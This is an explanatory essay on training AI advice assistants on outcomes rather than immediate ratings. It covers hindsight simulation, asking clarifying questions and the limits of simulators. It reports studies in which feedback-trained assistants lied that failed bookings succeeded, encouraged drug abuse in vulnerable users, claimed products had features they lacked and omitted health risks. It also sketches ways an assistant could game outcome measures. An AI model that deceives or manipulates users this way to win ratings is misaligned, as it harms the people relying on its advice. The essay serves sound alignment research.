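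## Training assistants on outcomes instead of ratings

A trial shows a developer which of two finished assistants gives better advice. If the developer could also score individual answers by their outcomes, it could train the assistant on those scores instead of relying largely on ratings, as developers do now. But training requires many scored answers quickly, and the office manager won't know for a year whether she was right to quit.

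### What a rater has to predict

A user who rates advice as soon as she reads it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences her guess. The café owner who mistook a flatterer for the 80% adviser expected to make $30,000 by expanding, but on average she would lose $6,000. If she rates the advice before she sees the results, her rating will reflect the gain she expects. Training on ratings like hers rewards an assistant for raising users' expectations, which is easier than improving their results.

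In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs up and down from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether they should travel at all. In another task, only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug abuse. It learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy than they had before training.

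Meta has trained on feedback from real users of its chatbot, who can mark a reply with a heart and do so for about 1 reply in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a training score alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, but its tone became bubblier and its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Pushing this training too far produced assistants that kept ending their replies with "Bye! Sending Love!".

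A developer can try to correct the ratings instead of replacing them. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest change to ordinary training that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the original model. That would remove one known fault, but an assistant that doesn't flatter can still give useless advice.

### Hindsight simulation

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed letting raters see what happened before they judge. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main experiment used an online shop, where the assistant knows the features of three products and the customer doesn't:

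1. A simulated customer tells the assistant what she needs, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and asks for advice.
2. She buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A model other than the assistant simulates the result. For example, she gets the TV home and finds that it isn't 8K.
4. A simulated rater compares two such shopping trips, knowing how each ended, and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these choices, just as it would train on ordinary ratings.

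Ordinary training leaves out the third step, so the rater judges what Liang and colleagues call the foresight value of the advice. With the third step, she judges its hindsight value. In a simplified version of their notation, if a conversation $c$ leads the user to take action $a_c$, then

$$\text{foresight value} = \sum_s b(s \mid c)\,u(a_c, s) \qquad \text{hindsight value} = \sum_s P(s)\,u(a_c, s)$$

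where $b(s \mid c)$ is the probability the rater gives to state $s$ after the conversation, and $P(s)$ is the simulator's probability, based on the facts of the case. The assistant can raise the foresight value by changing what the user does or by changing what the rater believes. It can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does. For the misled café owner, the foresight value is $30,000 and the hindsight value is −$6,000.

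To check the results, Liang and colleagues scored each shopping trip with a utility measure they had not used to train the assistant. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. If the shopper needs an 8K TV and the shop has them at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one 0.77.

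These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| How the assistant was trained | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, large model as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, assistant's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. By the end, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed, and customers would on average have been better off not visiting the shop. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose, although satisfaction ended far lower than with immediate ratings. The resulting utility of 0.18 was modest, since a perfect adviser would score 1 whenever the shop had a suitable product.

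Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people, who each shopped in one of ten scenarios. Participants rated the assistant after choosing. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

| Assistant trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
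| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant, even though one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

### How much the shopping results show

By the usual test, the difference in utility is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), but that test overstates the evidence. The researchers had prepared the assistants' answers in advance, so people who asked the same assistant the same thing in the same scenario read the same text. This makes the study closer to a comparison of ten pairs of scripts than of 200 independent conversations. Still, the hindsight-trained assistant did consistently better across the ten pairs.

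Participants also shopped for needs that the researchers had given them, with none of their own money at stake. In training, both the customers and the raters were language models. Liang and colleagues compared the simulated rater with people in ten other scenarios, and it agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but a rater that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still do so in all ten scenarios about once in 18 tries.

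The method also improved simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, and the shopping assistant scored better on general tests of truthfulness. It improved much less on sycophancy, measured by how far its answers shifted with the user's stated preferences. That score fell from 0.685 to 0.667, while ordinary training raised it to 0.700.

All three tasks come with a list of facts that settles whether the choice was right, which personal advice lacks. The simulator can look up whether the TV is 8K, but nobody has such a list for the office manager's next job. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do limited damage because they don't depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading her about them. They are right about that incentive, but an assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose café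 branches succeed 50% of the time in the simulator but only 40% of the time in reality. Expanding then appears to earn $5,000 on average, and training rewards the assistant for advising every owner to expand, when doing so actually loses an average of $6,000.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as the simulated period grows, provided that later consequences count for less than earlier ones. If each month counts 1% less than the month before, the first year carries only about 11% of the total weight, and the first ten years carry 70%. In one of Williams and colleagues' tasks, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, before the harm occurred, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks.

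### What ordinary training did to the assistant's honesty

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), examined what the shopping assistant had learned from immediate ratings. When a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% of the time after. When the listing didn't mention the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

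The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability it assigned to each answer. Training changed these probabilities little. The model could still identify which products had the feature, but its statements to customers depended much less on whether a product had it.

Half-truths became the most damaging fault after training. A true but misleading statement was associated with a loss of 0.49 in the customer's utility before training and 0.89 afterward. The harm from unsupported claims stayed about the same. This is a good argument for scoring outcomes, because a fact-checker would pass a half-truth that leads someone to buy the wrong product.

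### Asking before advising

An assistant can also use decision value while giving advice, to decide whether to ask the user a question first. The calculation is again the value of information, with the user's answer as the message.

In the earlier example, 70 of the 100 people who lean toward quitting are right, and a wrong choice costs $10,000. An assistant that knows nothing else should recommend quitting to everyone, for an expected loss of $3,000 per person. But suppose it can ask whether the person has six months' savings. Of the 60 who do, 90% should quit, and of the 40 who don't, only 40% should. If the assistant recommends quitting to the first group and staying to the second, the expected loss falls to $2,200 per person. Asking saves an expected $800 per person, so the assistant should ask unless the user would pay more than that to avoid answering.

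Suppose the assistant could ask a user who is deciding whether to quit her job how long she has worked there. Among long-serving employees 85% should quit, and among the rest 55% should. The answer would change how confident the assistant should be, but it should recommend quitting either way, so asking wouldn't improve its recommendation. Methods that choose questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, like the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), can still score such questions as useful.

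Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models decide whether to ask a question in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The model estimated how likely each possible goal or diagnosis was, imagined the answers to each question, and asked only if the expected gain exceeded a set penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. It did worse when the penalty was high, scoring −0.96 at the highest penalty, where never asking scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities would not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated what its questions were worth. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

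*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a household assistant that cooks for someone with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. The assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and did so with about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering task, the method also asked fewer questions when the user could easily correct a wrong answer. This matters for advice because the office manager can correct a draft letter but not one she has already sent.

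The method looks just one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together, like the two medical tests that both had to be positive to justify treatment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it only on simulated users.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches by training an assistant to ask useful questions. They hid some of the details in detailed descriptions of images and rewarded the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user who answered only what it asked. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. So a skill learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But weighting the details by importance gave nearly the same scores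 as counting them equally, so the experiment is weak evidence that the assistant can tell an important question from a merely informative one.

### What an assistant can still game

Scoring outcomes removes the reward for raising expectations at the moment of rating. It leaves other ways to score well without helping.

Regret is an attractive target because people can report it, but they mostly regret what they did rather than what they failed to do. If café owners follow the 80% adviser, 12% of them open a branch that fails. An adviser that tells everyone to stay produces no failed branches and no visible regret, but leaves owners $13,200 worse off on average than the 80% adviser does. The shopping study had a mild form of this problem, since people who bought nothing never learned whether they had passed up a suitable product. A simulator can help by showing the rater the outcomes of both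 choices, including the one that would go unseen in real life.

An assistant can also influence what people report. If it warns everyone that the first year in a new job is miserable, more people may be pleasantly surprised and give higher ratings later, even if it recommended the wrong jobs. Records such as payslips are harder to influence, but they cover only some of what people want. An assistant trained on income would recommend the job that pays $5,000 more, even to the woman for whom the extra commuting costs $8,000.

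An assistant could learn to manipulate even the baseline. If the developer rewards it for how much the user's decision improves on the plan she was leaning toward, and the assistant itself asks about that plan, it could learn to ask in a way that draws out a worse one and then be rewarded for correcting it. The developer should record what she is leaning toward before the conversation starts.

Simulation can also be used to train systems for goals other than the user's benefit. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommendation system trained on simulated user engagement. The method resembles hindsight simulation, but it rewards the system for holding people's attention.

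### Real outcomes and simulated ones

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using signals such as reduced regret and progress toward goals. They acknowledge that these signals are delayed, sparse and noisy, so training drifts toward more plentiful signals.

Outcomes are very noisy. If one answer leads to a good outcome 60% of the time and another 50%, a developer would need to randomly assign nearly 400 users to each answer to tell reliably which is better. People rarely get the same answer to a personal question, so the developer would also have to train a model to generalize from these results.

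A user's next message arrives much sooner than the outcome of their decision. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training an assistant on follow-ups such as complaints and corrections. The method compares the assistant's reply with what it would have written had it known the user's reaction. This works when the assistant has ignored an instruction, but most bad advice goes wrong after the chat has ended.

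Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by using events that have already happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) gives a model only the information available at some past date, asks for a forecast, and scores it by what happened next. Old records can't directly score advice, because they show what happened to people who took an action, not what would have happened otherwise. Developers could still use them to train an assistant to estimate how often second branches succeed, and a calibrated probability is useful to business owners with very different stakes.

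Simulated outcomes are fast and cheap to collect, and results in medicine are promising so far. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that training on simulated interviews more than halved the rate at which a model underestimated urgency in 256 deliberately difficult cases. It also found that simulated tests could rank models but couldn't measure how much they differed in performance. *ResidencyRL* (2026) reports better diagnostic reasoning and fewer missed warning signs after similar training, but leaves the effect on real patients to future trials.

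Simulated people often change their minds too easily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models playing students with a particular misconception tended to drop it as soon as they got feedback, whether or not the feedback addressed it. Models that were better at solving problems were worse at staying in the role, so using more capable models may not fix this. An assistant trained on such users could learn that one mild objection is enough to change someone's mind.

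A simulator can also become less reliable as training goes on. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used one model's predictions of how well proposals would work to train another model to make them. Early on, 18% of the proposals that the fixed predictor rewarded were actually below average for their group. That share rose to 46% after 64 training steps and 55% after 128. The trained model had moved on to kinds of proposals that the predictor judged inaccurately.

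*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends continually recalibrating simulators against real records. The developer of an advice assistant could train it mostly on simulated outcomes, follow up with a random sample of consenting users, and correct the simulator wherever its predictions differ from those users' actual outcomes. The developer should keep some of these real outcomes out of training altogether, because once the assistant has been trained on a measure, a good score on that measure is weaker evidence that the advice helps.
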